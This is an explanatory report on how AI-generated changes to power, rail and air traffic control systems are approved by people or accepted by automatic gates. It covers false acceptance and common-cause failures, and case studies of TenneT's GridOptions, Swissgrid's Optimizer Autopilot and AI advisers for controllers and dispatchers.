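# Human approval and automated acceptance of AI-generated changes in power and transport control

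## How a change reaches a control system and who accepts it

Power grids, railways and air traffic networks run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. These systems open circuit breakers, adjust generator output and set signals. For most of their history, changes came from people or from simple automatic controllers that people had tuned, but AI systems now propose some too. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes how machine-learning tools can give control room staff real-time recommendations. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators.

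A person or an automatic test must accept a change before it takes effect. The proposer is the AI system, program or person that puts the change forward. Under human approval, a person with the authority to refuse the change decides whether to accept it. Under automated acceptance, the change takes effect without a person's decision because it passed an automatic test, called a gate. The gate applies an acceptance criterion, which is a written condition such as "no line above its rating". Much of the evidence on how acceptance fails comes from incidents that did not involve AI, but the route from proposal to equipment is largely the same whether a person, a program or an AI system proposes the change.

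### The layers of control

Field devices form the bottom layer of a control system. Sensors measure voltage, current or the presence of a train, and actuators such as breakers, switches and motors carry out physical actions. Local controllers form the next layer up, in a substation or a trackside cabinet. Each one repeatedly reads its sensors, compares the reading with a target value (the set point) and commands its actuators, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. NIST, the US standards institute, describes these layers in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and notes that many field devices can act on their own programming without instructions from the control centre. The standard example is the protective relay, which measures the current in a line and trips the breaker when the current passes a threshold, before a person could read the alarm.

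The control room oversees the local controllers through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers measurements from remote sites, displays them to operators and sends commands back. In one NIST example, the control centre polls its sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. A railway SCADA system collects the status of trains, signals and traction power and relays operators' commands. It can also issue its own commands, for instance to stop a train before it enters a flooded section of track.

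A grid control room also runs two programs that calculate the state of the grid. The first fits the latest measurements to the network model, the operator's computer model of the grid, to produce a state estimate, which is a picture of the whole grid at one moment. The second, contingency analysis, starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of one piece of equipment at a time and calculates whether anything else would overload. North American transmission operators must assess their grid this way at least every 30 minutes. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a review of control room practice, reports that they do it every five minutes. If either program fails to find a solution, staff therefore have time to repair the model before the 30-minute limit.

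Business and supplier systems connect to the control system from outside. Control systems were once isolated and ran proprietary software. Operators have since linked them to corporate networks, and technicians reach many field sites remotely for repairs. Suppliers make most of the software changes because the control algorithms are specialised. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, AI can enter at several layers, with predictive models mostly in the operating layers and language models mostly in the business networks.

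### Four kinds of change

Accepted changes differ widely in how soon they take effect and how long they last. Opening a breaker has an effect within seconds, while a new version of a controller's program may take weeks to reach the controller and then stay there for a decade.

| Kind of change | Example | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating instruction | Open a breaker; hold a train | Seconds by remote command, longer if a crew has to drive out | Send the opposite command, if the network can still take it |
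| Setting | Raise the current at which a relay trips | Seconds to load, but perhaps no visible effect until a fault | Restore the old value, once somebody notices |
| Network data | Enter a new rating for a line in the network model | At the next calculation, usually within minutes | Correct the entry; actions already taken on it stand |
| Software | Install a new version of a controller's program | After days or weeks of testing and scheduling | Reinstall the old version, sometimes on site |

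An operating instruction is often the easiest change to reverse, but its consequences may not be reversible. When a line opens, the power it carried shifts to other lines. If one of those overloads, its relay disconnects it, and the power shifts again. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the path to a cascading outage and a regional blackout. By then, closing the first line's breaker no longer restores power.

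The effect of a changed setting isn't always visible immediately. A new set point for a generator changes its output at once, but a wrong trip threshold in a relay may go unnoticed for months because the relay does nothing until a fault occurs. By then, people are unlikely to connect the relay's behavior to the earlier change.

Changing network data moves no equipment, but it is more than a clerical task because a gate tests proposals against the network model. A wrong rating in the model shifts the line between safe and unsafe for every later proposal, even though the gate still works as designed.

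Software is the slowest of the four, by design. NIST's guide calls for both the supplier and the user to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and for operators to deploy it incrementally through a system. This is close to what software engineers call a staged rollout, in which they release a change to a small share of devices first and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. Operators often have to plan the outage for an update days or weeks ahead. Undoing an update can be just as slow, because a technician may have to travel to devices in remote places. Equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, so an update may have to run on an operating system that its maker no longer supports.

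### From proposer to device

Suppose two parallel power lines run into a city. On a hot afternoon, contingency analysis predicts that if the first line failed, the second would carry 108% of its rating. An AI system, the proposer, suggests opening a breaker at a substation further out so that some of the power takes a third route.

The gate loads the current state estimate into a copy of the network model, opens the breaker in the copy and recalculates every flow. Then it removes the lines and generators one at a time and recalculates for each. If no line exceeds its rating in any of these cases, the gate accepts the proposal and sends the command to SCADA. The control server sends it to the remote terminal unit, the small computer that runs the substation's equipment. That unit opens the breaker, and the control room display shows it as open after the next poll. Under human approval, the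 result appears on an operator's screen before the command goes to SCADA, and the breaker stays closed until the operator agrees.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation a rule for language models. The model interprets the request and chooses the tools. A trusted solver, meaning conventional engineering software, does the arithmetic, and a verification gate checks the result against physical and operating limits before any number reaches an operator. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no answer. The paper's reason for the rule is that a language model presents wrong figures in the same format and with the same confidence as right ones, so an operator cannot tell them apart without running the solver again. A misreported voltage limit then passes straight into a decision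 about which generators to run. The rule addresses invented numbers but does less about a solver that calculates correctly from wrong data.

The remote terminal unit in the substation can reject a garbled command, but it has no network model and was not built to judge whether a breaker should be opened. Only the gate tests that. The control server sends the command because the gate passed it, and the remote terminal unit carries it out because it came from the control server.

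That is reasonable for a breaker, but less so when the chain runs through several organisations or departments. Suppose an engineer enters a rating of 1,200 amperes for a line that can carry only 1,020. The planning department's database accepts the entry because 1,200 is plausible for a line of that class. Overnight, the control room's network model imports the figure, and the import program checks only the file format because the database has already accepted the contents. The next day, the gate tests the AI system's proposals against 1,200. None of these three checks tests whether the line can actually carry that current.

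State estimates travel in the same way. If the estimator settles on a poor solution, with more power flowing into a point than out of it, the calculated flows may be wrong, and contingency analysis and the stability programs all start from those flows. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), guidance from the body that sets North American grid reliability standards, warns of this. The standards it explains require each operator to write down criteria for the quality of its analysis, such as the size of the mismatch or the number of contingencies the program failed to solve. In effect, each operator chooses its own acceptance criteria for the gate's inputs.

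Chains of AI agents have the same structure. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues point out that in a multi-agent system, one agent's action becomes another's observation, and minor errors spread as agents pass on their outputs. They add that some actions have irreversible effects, so a later agent may spot an error too late to correct it.

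### Where people come in

A person can approve each change, supervise a system that acts on its own, or review its actions afterwards. People often call any of these "human in the loop", which hides large differences in what the person can prevent.

Approval of each change is still the norm on the American grid. Anderson and colleagues write that little is automated and that human operators perform most control actions. Operators coordinate with field crews and other control centres by three-way communication, in which one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms it. Approval can also come from another organisation. The 18 reliability coordinators, who oversee whole regions of North America, can deny or delay a transmission operator's request to take equipment out of service.

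To explain how operators work, Anderson and colleagues draw on research into how experts decide under time pressure. An experienced operator recognises a pattern, thinks of one plausible action, runs through it mentally, and considers another only if the first looks inadequate. Many operators in the United States come from field work and know individual pieces of equipment by sound, vibration and temperature. The network model includes none of this, so the gate cannot use it. Operators can usually also predict the direction of an effect, for example that switching in a capacitor will raise the local voltage. Predicting its size is much harder when the grid is in an unusual state, so they turn to contingency analysis, which relies on the same state estimate and network model as the gate. An operator asked to approve the breaker command in the example would see a line loaded well below 1,200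 amperes and have little reason to object. The NERC standards also do not require that operators see the indicators of analysis quality, which a company may send to support staff instead.

Supervision means that the system acts first while a person watches and can intervene. Automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to keep supply and demand in balance, has long worked this way. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid extends the idea by activating reserves automatically. The supervisor needs a kill switch that stops the system or withdraws a change at once, and a fallback for running the network after the system has stopped. NIST's guide describes a fallback in steps, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation.

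Supervision is useful only if the supervisor can notice a problem and act before it fully develops. When power flows exceed the limits that guard against instability and cascading outages, North American operators have 15 minutes to bring them back within those limits, cutting off customers if necessary. A person can do a good deal in that time but cannot intervene when a relay trips in a fraction of a second. A NIST guide says that some control tasks need automatic controllers because humans cannot reliably meet the timing requirements. It also says that complex systems, such as air traffic control, need human operators to make sure each action serves the larger objective. These statements are compatible, but they do not address the wide range of changes that are slow enough for a person to check but too numerous to check properly.

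Reviewing a change after it has taken effect cannot prevent the immediate harm it causes, but it can reveal repeated errors so that engineers can correct the gate or the data behind it. This may be enough for a setting that a technician can restore, but it is plainly not enough for an instruction that sends a train onto an occupied track.

### How many unsafe changes get through

A gate can accept an unsafe change (a false acceptance) or reject a safe one (a false rejection).

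In a hypothetical example, an AI system proposes 1,000 changes a day, of which 20 (2%) are unsafe. Checking every change by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 33 hours of work a day, so the operator installs an automated check. If the check misses 5% of unsafe changes, it stops 19 of the 20 and lets one through each day, on average.

If the gate wrongly refuses 1% of the 980 safe changes proposed each day, it turns down about ten of them along with the 19 unsafe ones, so roughly a third of its refusals are mistakes. The share is this high because safe proposals far outnumber unsafe ones, which is why CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of genuine ones. Refusing a sound plan to relieve an overloaded line leaves it overloaded, and staff who see many bad refusals will look for a way around the gate.

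The usual remedy for false acceptance is a second gate. Let *p* be the probability that a gate misses an unsafe change, here 0.05. If the second gate has the same miss rate and its errors are completely unrelated to the first gate's, both miss with probability *p*², or 0.0025. Multiplied by 20 unsafe proposals, that gives 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days. A twentyfold improvement for the price of one more test is a very good bargain. (There is a cost on the other side. If the second gate also refuses 1% of safe changes, independently of the first, false rejections roughly double, to about 20 a day.)

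But the errors of two gates are seldom unrelated. Both may read the same network model, run the same supplier's software, or apply criteria that the same team wrote. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two safeguards at once. Suppose that a share *c* of the first gate's misses comes from such faults. In those cases the second gate is certain to miss too. In the remaining cases it misses with its ordinary probability *p*. The probability that both miss is then

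*c·p* + (1 − *c*)·*p*²

With *c* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.05, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.0015, for a total of 0.0215. At 20 unsafe proposals a day, that gives 0.43 false acceptances a day, or about three a week. The second gate therefore cuts false acceptances by a little more than half, compared with 95% if the gates were independent.

Nearly all of the 0.43 comes from the first term. If engineers improved the second gate until it caught every unsafe change outside the shared faults, the total would fall only to 0.40. Reducing *c* to 0.1 would lower it much further, to 0.145 a day, or about one a week. With gates this good, shared faults account for most of the total once *c* exceeds about 5%. But nobody can read *c* off a specification sheet, and watching the gates doesn't reveal it either, since two gates that agree every day for a year might both be good or might share a blind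 spot.

The formula also applies to people. An operator who approves changes after a gate has passed them is a second safeguard, and *c* then depends on how much of the operator's evidence comes from the gate's own model. In the example of the mistyped rating, every gate and operator that checked the breaker command against 1,200 amperes would pass it, however many there were.

Independent validation, a check that does not rely on the data, software or people behind the proposal, lowers *c*. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants have long used it. Their safety instrumented systems have their own sensors, logic and actuators, and bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. NIST explains that engineers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some newer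 designs let the two communicate or combine them in a single device, which gives the control system more information but also means that a single fault could affect both.

On a grid, the nearest equivalent is the protective relay, which measures the current directly and does not use the network model. In the example, it would trip the line before the wires overheated. The equipment would survive, but the power would move to neighbouring lines, so the false acceptance would cause an outage and perhaps start a cascade. However, if an engineer had calculated the relay's threshold from the same mistyped rating, the relay would let the line overheat.

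## Two grid control rooms: advice at TenneT, automatic action at Swissgrid

TenneT and Swissgrid, which run the Dutch and Swiss high-voltage grids, have both brought AI tools into their control rooms. TenneT's GridOptions tool proposes ways to reconnect substations so that lines do not overload, and an operator chooses whether to use them. Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot calls up reserve power on its own, and operators review the results later. The Swiss tool also gave advice at first, but operators hardly used it, and within about five months in 2025 Swissgrid made it automatic.

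### How GridOptions builds a day plan

Lines and transformers in a high-voltage substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. The substation works as a single junction until an operator opens the coupler, which splits it into two junctions, and power that flowed between them takes another route. Operators can steer power away from a heavily loaded line by choosing which lines connect to which busbar, without paying a power station to change its output.

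*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version of the tool. It covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where land is fairly cheap and solar developers keep asking for connections. Operators already check every evening whether the grid can carry the next day's forecast flows. The tool runs during that check, so it can take about an hour. It can suggest rearranging nine substations and opening at most three couplers at once.

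The limits are so tight because there are too many combinations to check without them. Suppose each substation could stay whole or split in ten ways. Nine substations would then have 11⁹ combinations, about 2.4 billion. If no more than three may split at once, 87,691 remain. Checking each of those for each hour of a day, with the grid intact and after each of 50 possible failures, still takes about 107 million power flow calculations.

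The tool gets through this work with an approximation known as DC load flow. It ignores losses and differences in voltage level, so that the flow on a line depends only on the voltage angles θ at its two ends and the line's reactance *x*:

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / *x*

Because this equation is linear, the program does not have to solve the whole network again for each failure. If line *k* fails, the new flow on line *l* is *f*ₗ + *d*·*f*ₖ, where *d* is the share of line *k*'s flow that shifts to line *l*. This share is fixed for a given grid layout. For example, if line *l* carries 80 MW, line *k* carries 100 MW and *d* is 0.6, line *l* will carry 140 MW after line *k* fails. A similar shortcut works for splitting a busbar. The program also rejects some layouts before calculating anything, such as those where a single failure would cut off part of the network.

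The developers call the next filter Tetris selection. For each hour, it keeps only the layouts that stay within limits, both with the grid intact and after any single failure. It picks the layout that remains valid for the longest stretch of the day, moves to the hour with the fewest picks so far, and repeats. This favours layouts that operators can leave unchanged for hours.

The program then combines the surviving layouts into day plans. Each layout at each hour is a point in a graph, and each step from one hour to the next has a penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of the loading of the intact grid, the loading after a failure, how often operators have to switch, how many couplers are open, and how much changes at each switch. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. The program draws many sets of weights at random and keeps the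 best plans for each, so nobody has to decide how much line loading one extra switching action is worth. It then groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30 substantially different plans.

Only these plans go through a full AC calculation, which includes voltages and losses, in the commercial simulator TenneT uses in daily operations. A dashboard then shows the highest loading in each hour of each plan and marks hours above warning thresholds in yellow and red. The default plan keeps all couplers closed, and operators prefer it whenever it works. If it doesn't, they compare the alternatives, look at individual lines and open a drawing of the switches they would have to move.

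(None of this involves machine learning. The first version is a large search followed by a shortest-path calculation, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to speed it up later. They call the tool AI in the broader sense.)

According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved several congested hours. These are promising early cases, and the researchers left a count over many congested days to a separate article.

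The full AC calculation catches errors introduced by the approximation, but not a wrong forecast or line rating, because both calculations share those inputs (the *c* of the two-gate formula). The developers write that day-ahead data usually contains flaws, and they suggest checking plans afterwards against snapshots of the real grid. When the final calculation colours an hour red, the operator may still choose the plan, perhaps because the default has many more red hours.

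### Too many new plans

The original idea was to produce a new set of plans every day, but TenneT dropped it for the first deployment. The calculation could keep operators waiting too long, and they could not absorb two dozen unfamiliar plans each evening, because they have to understand a plan thoroughly before using it on the real grid.

TenneT therefore gave its operators a fixed shortlist of plans. Every day the simulator recalculates these plans against the new forecast, and the operator chooses among them. The large search runs offline on historical days. About once a month, developers and operators review the results and decide which plans to add to the shortlist.

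Human approval now consists of a slow, careful monthly review, without a deadline the same evening, and a nightly choice between plans that the operator already knows. The list may not include the best plan for an unusual day, but that seems worth accepting for a tool whose plans people have to carry out, sometimes by telephoning instructions for a switching action.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested how well operators could work with GridOptions. All eight senior operators who used the tool took part, one at a time, in the control room. Each answered questions about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks. Three came back for a second session, two because they had done very well and one for having done less well. They carried out a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, then rated workload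 and usability.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI support | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

None of the eight operators failed a task. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The group had little experience with AI tools and was mildly positive about them.

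All three operators reported a workload of exactly zero, which probably reflects the tasks as much as the tool. They were the whole user group, so the sample could hardly have been larger, but three people are very few for usability and workload scores. Viebahn, who works at TenneT, is also the first author of the paper describing the tool. A more serious limitation, acknowledged in the study, is that the operators never saw a poor plan. The results therefore show that they can operate GridOptions, but not whether they would notice a poor plan or wrongly accept one. Researchers have studied that question with people in air and rail traffic control.

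Operators sometimes skipped the drawings that show which switches to move, because they already knew the actions, which is natural when the shortlist is fixed. But the drawings are the last place in the tool where someone might notice that a familiar plan doesn't suit the substation that day, for instance because a crew is working there.

GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Viebahn and colleagues argue that this makes operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. This is plausible, and a simple test would be to mix in some bad plans and see whether operators accept them.

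*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at TenneT, reports that GridOptions was still purely advisory in October 2025. It describes operators who face more unexpected congestion and have to combine information from many separate systems. TenneT's programme for future control rooms aims to strengthen operators' skills over time and explicitly not to replace or deskill them. Swissgrid faced similar pressures and removed operators from individual decisions.

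### What the Autopilot decides

Generation and consumption have to match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Schweiz 2026–2030* describes three layers of reserve for correcting imbalances. Power plants providing primary reserves respond directly to the frequency within seconds. Secondary reserves take over within minutes, following an automatic signal from Swissgrid. If the imbalance lasts longer than about 15 minutes, tertiary reserves relieve the secondary ones, which are then free for the next imbalance. Tertiary reserves were traditionally activated manually and are usually cheaper than secondary reserves.

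The Autopilot forecasts the imbalance and market prices, then activates tertiary energy before the imbalance has fully developed, which reduces the need for the more expensive secondary reserve. According to Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, the tool uses tertiary energy first and keeps secondary energy for critical situations. It determines how much energy to call, in which direction and from which market, and selects the cheapest offers.

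Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap* (English edition) lists the product rules, which determine the timing, as they stood in February 2026. Offers ranged from 5 to 100 MW, and bidding closed 25 minutes before the hour. Swissgrid had to send its signal at least 2.5 minutes before a plant began to change its output. The plant then had ten minutes to reach the full amount, and each delivery lasted 15 minutes.

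A simple balance shows what happens when the forecast is wrong. Let *D* be the actual shortage in megawatts and *T* the tertiary energy that the Autopilot has called. Leaving aside exchanges with other countries, the secondary reserve has to supply

*S* = *D* − *T*

If the forecast is a shortage of 300 MW and the Autopilot calls exactly 300 MW, then *S* is the forecast error. If the actual shortage is 320 MW, the secondary reserve adds 20 MW. But if the clouds clear, solar output jumps and Switzerland ends up with a surplus of 100 MW, *S* is −400 MW. Swissgrid is then asking some plants to produce 300 MW more while asking others to cut 400 MW.

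Something similar happened on two days in early 2025, which the Swiss electricity regulator, ElCom, reviews in *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026). On the morning of 3 February, Swissgrid called more than 200 MW of secondary and tertiary energy in opposite directions within a short time. The average shortage in that period was only 86 MW, yet the price of balancing energy passed €3,000 per megawatt-hour. ElCom asks how far the Optimizer acted unfavourably and recommends developing it further to reduce such opposing calls. Fewer offers of secondary energy that morning also pushed up the price.

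On 2 March the weather changed abruptly at around 1 p.m. Solar output rose from below forecast to above it, but calls for extra tertiary energy continued even though Switzerland already had a surplus. By 2 p.m. the secondary reserve was removing about 300 MW from the grid. ElCom blames the weather and a schedule that adapted too slowly, and says only that the Optimizer may have contributed.

Both days came before the switch to automatic operation, when the Optimizer was still an advisory tool and operators made the final decisions, so human approval did not prevent the opposing calls. ElCom does not say in its account of the two days whether the operators were following the tool's advice.

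### From ignored advice to automatic action

The Optimizer grew out of several master's theses, and operators have had it since May 2024. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a Swissgrid blog post, that the control room was sceptical. Operators objected, "We've been activating control energy for decades", and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. The tool also took a lot of time to use, and operators didn't use it on busy shifts.

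Swissgrid first brought in interns, who assisted in the control centre and helped raise the share of time the Optimizer was in use. The teams then decided at a joint meeting to try automatic operation. They turned the advisory tool into one that feeds its recommendations directly into operations, and brought it into service between January and May 2025. The roadmap dates the start of autopilot mode to April.

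Operators' low use of the advice was itself a reason to automate at Swissgrid, because much of the trouble lay in the effort of using it. This is an odd path to automation, since one might expect operators to stop confirming each step only after following a tool's advice for a year and finding that they almost never overrule it. The stated goal was to make the usage rate as high as possible. Automatic operation achieves that, but the usage rate is a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

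Swissgrid had some other evidence. Its German-language annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, says the benefit was clear early on, feasibility was proven sooner than planned, and shift staff were closely involved. The interns' period may also have served as a trial in which people still confirmed each activation. Steiner's account gives no figures for how often operators disagreed with the tool, or how often they were right when they did.

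Swissgrid's public descriptions of the Autopilot, in German and English, omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the acceptance step. They give no limit on how much energy the Autopilot may call without human involvement, and they mention no check on a call before the signal goes out. They also don't describe the fallback or when the system hands control back. Operators can presumably override the Autopilot, but the descriptions don't specify whether that means cancelling a single call or switching off the whole system.

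Sources differ even in their basic description of the system. The annual report says that it derives *Empfehlungen*, recommendations, for using reserves. Steiner writes that it decides for itself and activates energy "fully automatically". Both can be true in a sense, but the system's recommendations are commands if nobody has to confirm them.

According to a paper on automated grid operation from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, such operation always needs a fallback for technical failures, such as safe operating states, redundant automatic systems or trained operators who step in by hand. For Swissgrid, trained operators would be the obvious choice because they did this job themselves until recently, but this works only as long as they still know how to do it.

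### Why the two tasks differ

| | GridOptions | Optimizer Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | An evening, for the next day | Minutes, for the next quarter-hour |
| Number of decisions | About one plan a day | Up to 96 a day, if it decides once per quarter-hour |
| Reversing a decision | Switch back, which for some equipment takes a crew on site | Choose differently for the next quarter-hour; the money is gone |
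| Size of a possible error | An overloaded line in one region, and an outage if it spreads | A few hundred megawatts in the wrong direction, at a high price |

Balancing is the better candidate for automation on most of these counts. Its errors are frequent, mostly small and short-lived, and the secondary reserve corrects them by responding to the actual imbalance, whatever the forecast was. In this respect the reserve works somewhat like the protective relay on a power line. No similar mechanism corrects a bad substation layout, which may look harmless all day until a line fails and the relays disconnect whatever overloads.

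Secondary reserve is limited, however. On 12 February 2025 an outage at the Bieudron hydroelectric plant left Switzerland short by 896 MW for a quarter of an hour, and Swissgrid needed more than 400 MW of secondary energy. If tertiary plants had been running 300 MW in the wrong direction at that moment, the secondary reserve would have had to make up for that as well. The gap between the worst balancing error and the usual one is therefore larger than their prices suggest, because the worst error also uses up reserve needed for other problems.

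### The case for automatic activation, and against it

Swissgrid's main argument for automatic action is workload. According to the project page, staff have hardly any time for manual analysis on a busy day, and the problem in real time exceeds what people can analyse. At two minutes each, 96 approvals would take a little over three hours a day, which a control room could staff, as the interns show, so the number of decisions alone does not justify automatic action. The stronger form of the argument is that an operator interrupted every quarter of an hour to check the same screen has less attention for a failing transformer, and will sooner or later approve without looking.

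Speed is only a partial argument for automation. A person can decide within a quarter-hour, and people did for decades, but a program is better at revising the decision whenever a new forecast arrives. Slow revision was part of the problem on 2 March. But if the forecast is bad, a program that revises quickly only repeats the mistake sooner. An operator who is watching live measurements can see that the sun has come out and has evidence to question the forecast.

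Swissgrid (2026) reports that its procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, mainly because of better procurement and the Autopilot. According to the annual report, the Optimizer saved tens of millions of francs. In a press release, Swissgrid (2026) also reports that activations of secondary energy fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and attributes part of this fall to the AI tool.

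It is hard to tell how large a part the Autopilot played. The industry's solar forecasts improved in the same year, and a price ceiling for mandatory secondary offers took effect in March 2025. Large imbalances also became rarer. ElCom counted 33 quarter-hours with a shortage of more than 1,000 MW in 2024 and none in 2025. The Autopilot very likely saved some money, since it replaces expensive energy with cheaper energy. A convincing estimate would require comparing similar days with and without it, or replaying past days using only the forecasts available at the time.

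A long-standing objection to automation is that people lose skills they no longer use. It has some force here because tertiary activation was the manual part of balancing, and operators who stop doing it will eventually be slow at it when the Autopilot fails. Swissgrid replies that operators keep an overview and regularly check and categorise the results. This keeps them familiar with the system, but it doesn't give them practice at making decisions under time pressure. Regular shifts without the Autopilot, or drills on a simulator, would maintain that skill better. They would reduce the savings, but probably not by much.

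The other objection is that oversight now comes after the fact. This matters little for a single activation, because the delivery is over in 15 minutes and the next one can be different. Later review can still catch opposing calls, which may look reasonable one at a time, but it has to be prompt. ElCom did not publish its questions about February and March 2025 until May 2026. With an internal check that flagged every quarter-hour in which secondary and tertiary energy ran in opposite directions, Swissgrid could ask the same question the next morning. It may well have such a check, since the data is simple and the company says it keeps improving the tool.

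### An advisory pilot in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, is piloting a different kind of AI in an advisory role. The pilot uses a large language model to help process requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the tool, OATI Genie, should spot anomalies in new requests, identify the transmission paths they affect and suggest next steps based on procedures and similar past cases. It cites the documents it retrieves so that operators can look them up. Operators keep the final decision. Users were due to start testing the prototype by the end of 2025.

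Time is less of a constraint here than in balancing, but the volume is high and the work repetitive, and under those conditions people start to approve requests without checking them carefully. The requests also feed later market and reliability studies. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that CAISO could technically let every request flow straight into the market and reliability systems, but that doing so without proper validation would put reliability at risk.

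## Air and rail traffic controllers deciding on AI advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, leads people to approve bad AI advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject good advice. Both errors are common in experiments with students, who in some cases followed more than half of the wrong advice. There is much less evidence on professional air and rail traffic controllers. They readily criticise AI advice when researchers ask them to, but this does not show that they would catch a wrong instruction on a busy shift.

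### What an air traffic controller sees

A controller in charge of a sector, or block of airspace, follows the aircraft on a radar display and records instructions on flight strips, one for each aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British air traffic company NATS trains new controllers. Trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They also learn to make each instruction fail-safe, which means it should leave the aircraft safely separated even if no further instruction follows. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* notes that controllers in airport towers also watch the runways by eye.

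The time a controller has to resolve a conflict depends on its geometry. Two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 85 nautical miles apart when the controller spots the conflict, five minutes remain before they breach the 5-mile separation minimum. In that time the controller has to choose a solution, radio it, hear the pilot repeat it and wait for the aircraft to turn, perhaps while handling fifteen other aircraft in the sector.

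Software already warns controllers of conflicts and predicts flight paths. But according to Carvell and colleagues, no system in operation suggests how to resolve a conflict, so researchers test AI advice in simulators. In MAHALO, an earlier EU project, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden received advice from a machine-learning system. According to Westin, Borst and colleagues in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, controllers could accept the advised heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only those in the Swedish sessions could also reject the advice and redirect the other aircraft.

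More recently, British controllers watched two AI agents run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon optimises the paths of many aircraft together. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked the controllers to think aloud as they watched, and the controllers quickly found fault. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". (At that speed, gaining one mile takes five minutes.) The controllers were also baffled that Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. They became steadily more negative about an agent when it repeated a mistake.

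These sessions show that controllers can recognise poor advice when that is their only task. But both of Hawk's mistakes were on the cautious side, and the preliminary findings include no count of dangerous instructions caught or missed. Such a count would also be difficult to make because, although a breach of the 5-mile minimum is easy to spot, much of good controlling depends on judgement. When Carvell and colleagues put AI agents through exercises from the NATS course, instructors graded them on a four-point scale and an assessor weighed the written reports, without a fixed pass mark.

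### What a train dispatcher sees

On German railways, two people share the equivalent job. A train dispatcher watches a long stretch of line or a larger network and decides, for instance, which train goes first. A signal setter, who is responsible for a small area, carries out the decision. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a tool that the German rail infrastructure company is piloting in six areas, each with 500 to 2,200 trains a day.

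The program takes a snapshot of the trains, the timetable and the closed tracks, then searches for the routes, speeds and train order that cause the least delay. It has 60 seconds to search, and it uses a solution only if it can prove that the solution is within 10% of the best possible one. Machine learning supplies some hints about where to search. The program usually looks 20 minutes ahead because too much changes over a longer period. Before it displays a recommendation, it checks the result against the latest train positions, since trains have moved during the calculation.

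The dispatcher sees the recommendation in a separate window, which shows the trains involved, the place and the time left to act, and then has to find the same trains in the main control system and judge whether the advice makes sense. If it does, the dispatcher phones the signal setter. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in very stressful situations with many conflicts. The tool should help most in those situations. Swissgrid's operators also did not use their advisory tool on busy shifts, so a heavy workload does not always make people more likely to accept advice.

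Bad dispatching advice mostly causes train delays, because a safety system called the interlocking keeps signallers from setting conflicting routes. It prevents them from authorising a second train to enter an occupied section, as Balfe and colleagues explain in *Impact of automation*. No comparable system checks an air traffic controller's instruction to a pilot, although collision warning systems on board give some protection.

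DB InfraGO plans to move the recommendations into the main control system. The dispatcher will accept or reject each one on screen, and an accepted recommendation will go to the signal setter, who can also accept or reject it. The two will need to talk only if they disagree. This will remove most of the effort that now keeps people from using the advice. But a recommendation now lapses unless the dispatcher takes several steps, whereas in the new design accepting it may be the quickest way for a busy person to deal with a warning symbol. The signal setter is a useful second check where local knowledge matters, but otherwise both people will be judging the same recommendation from much the same information.

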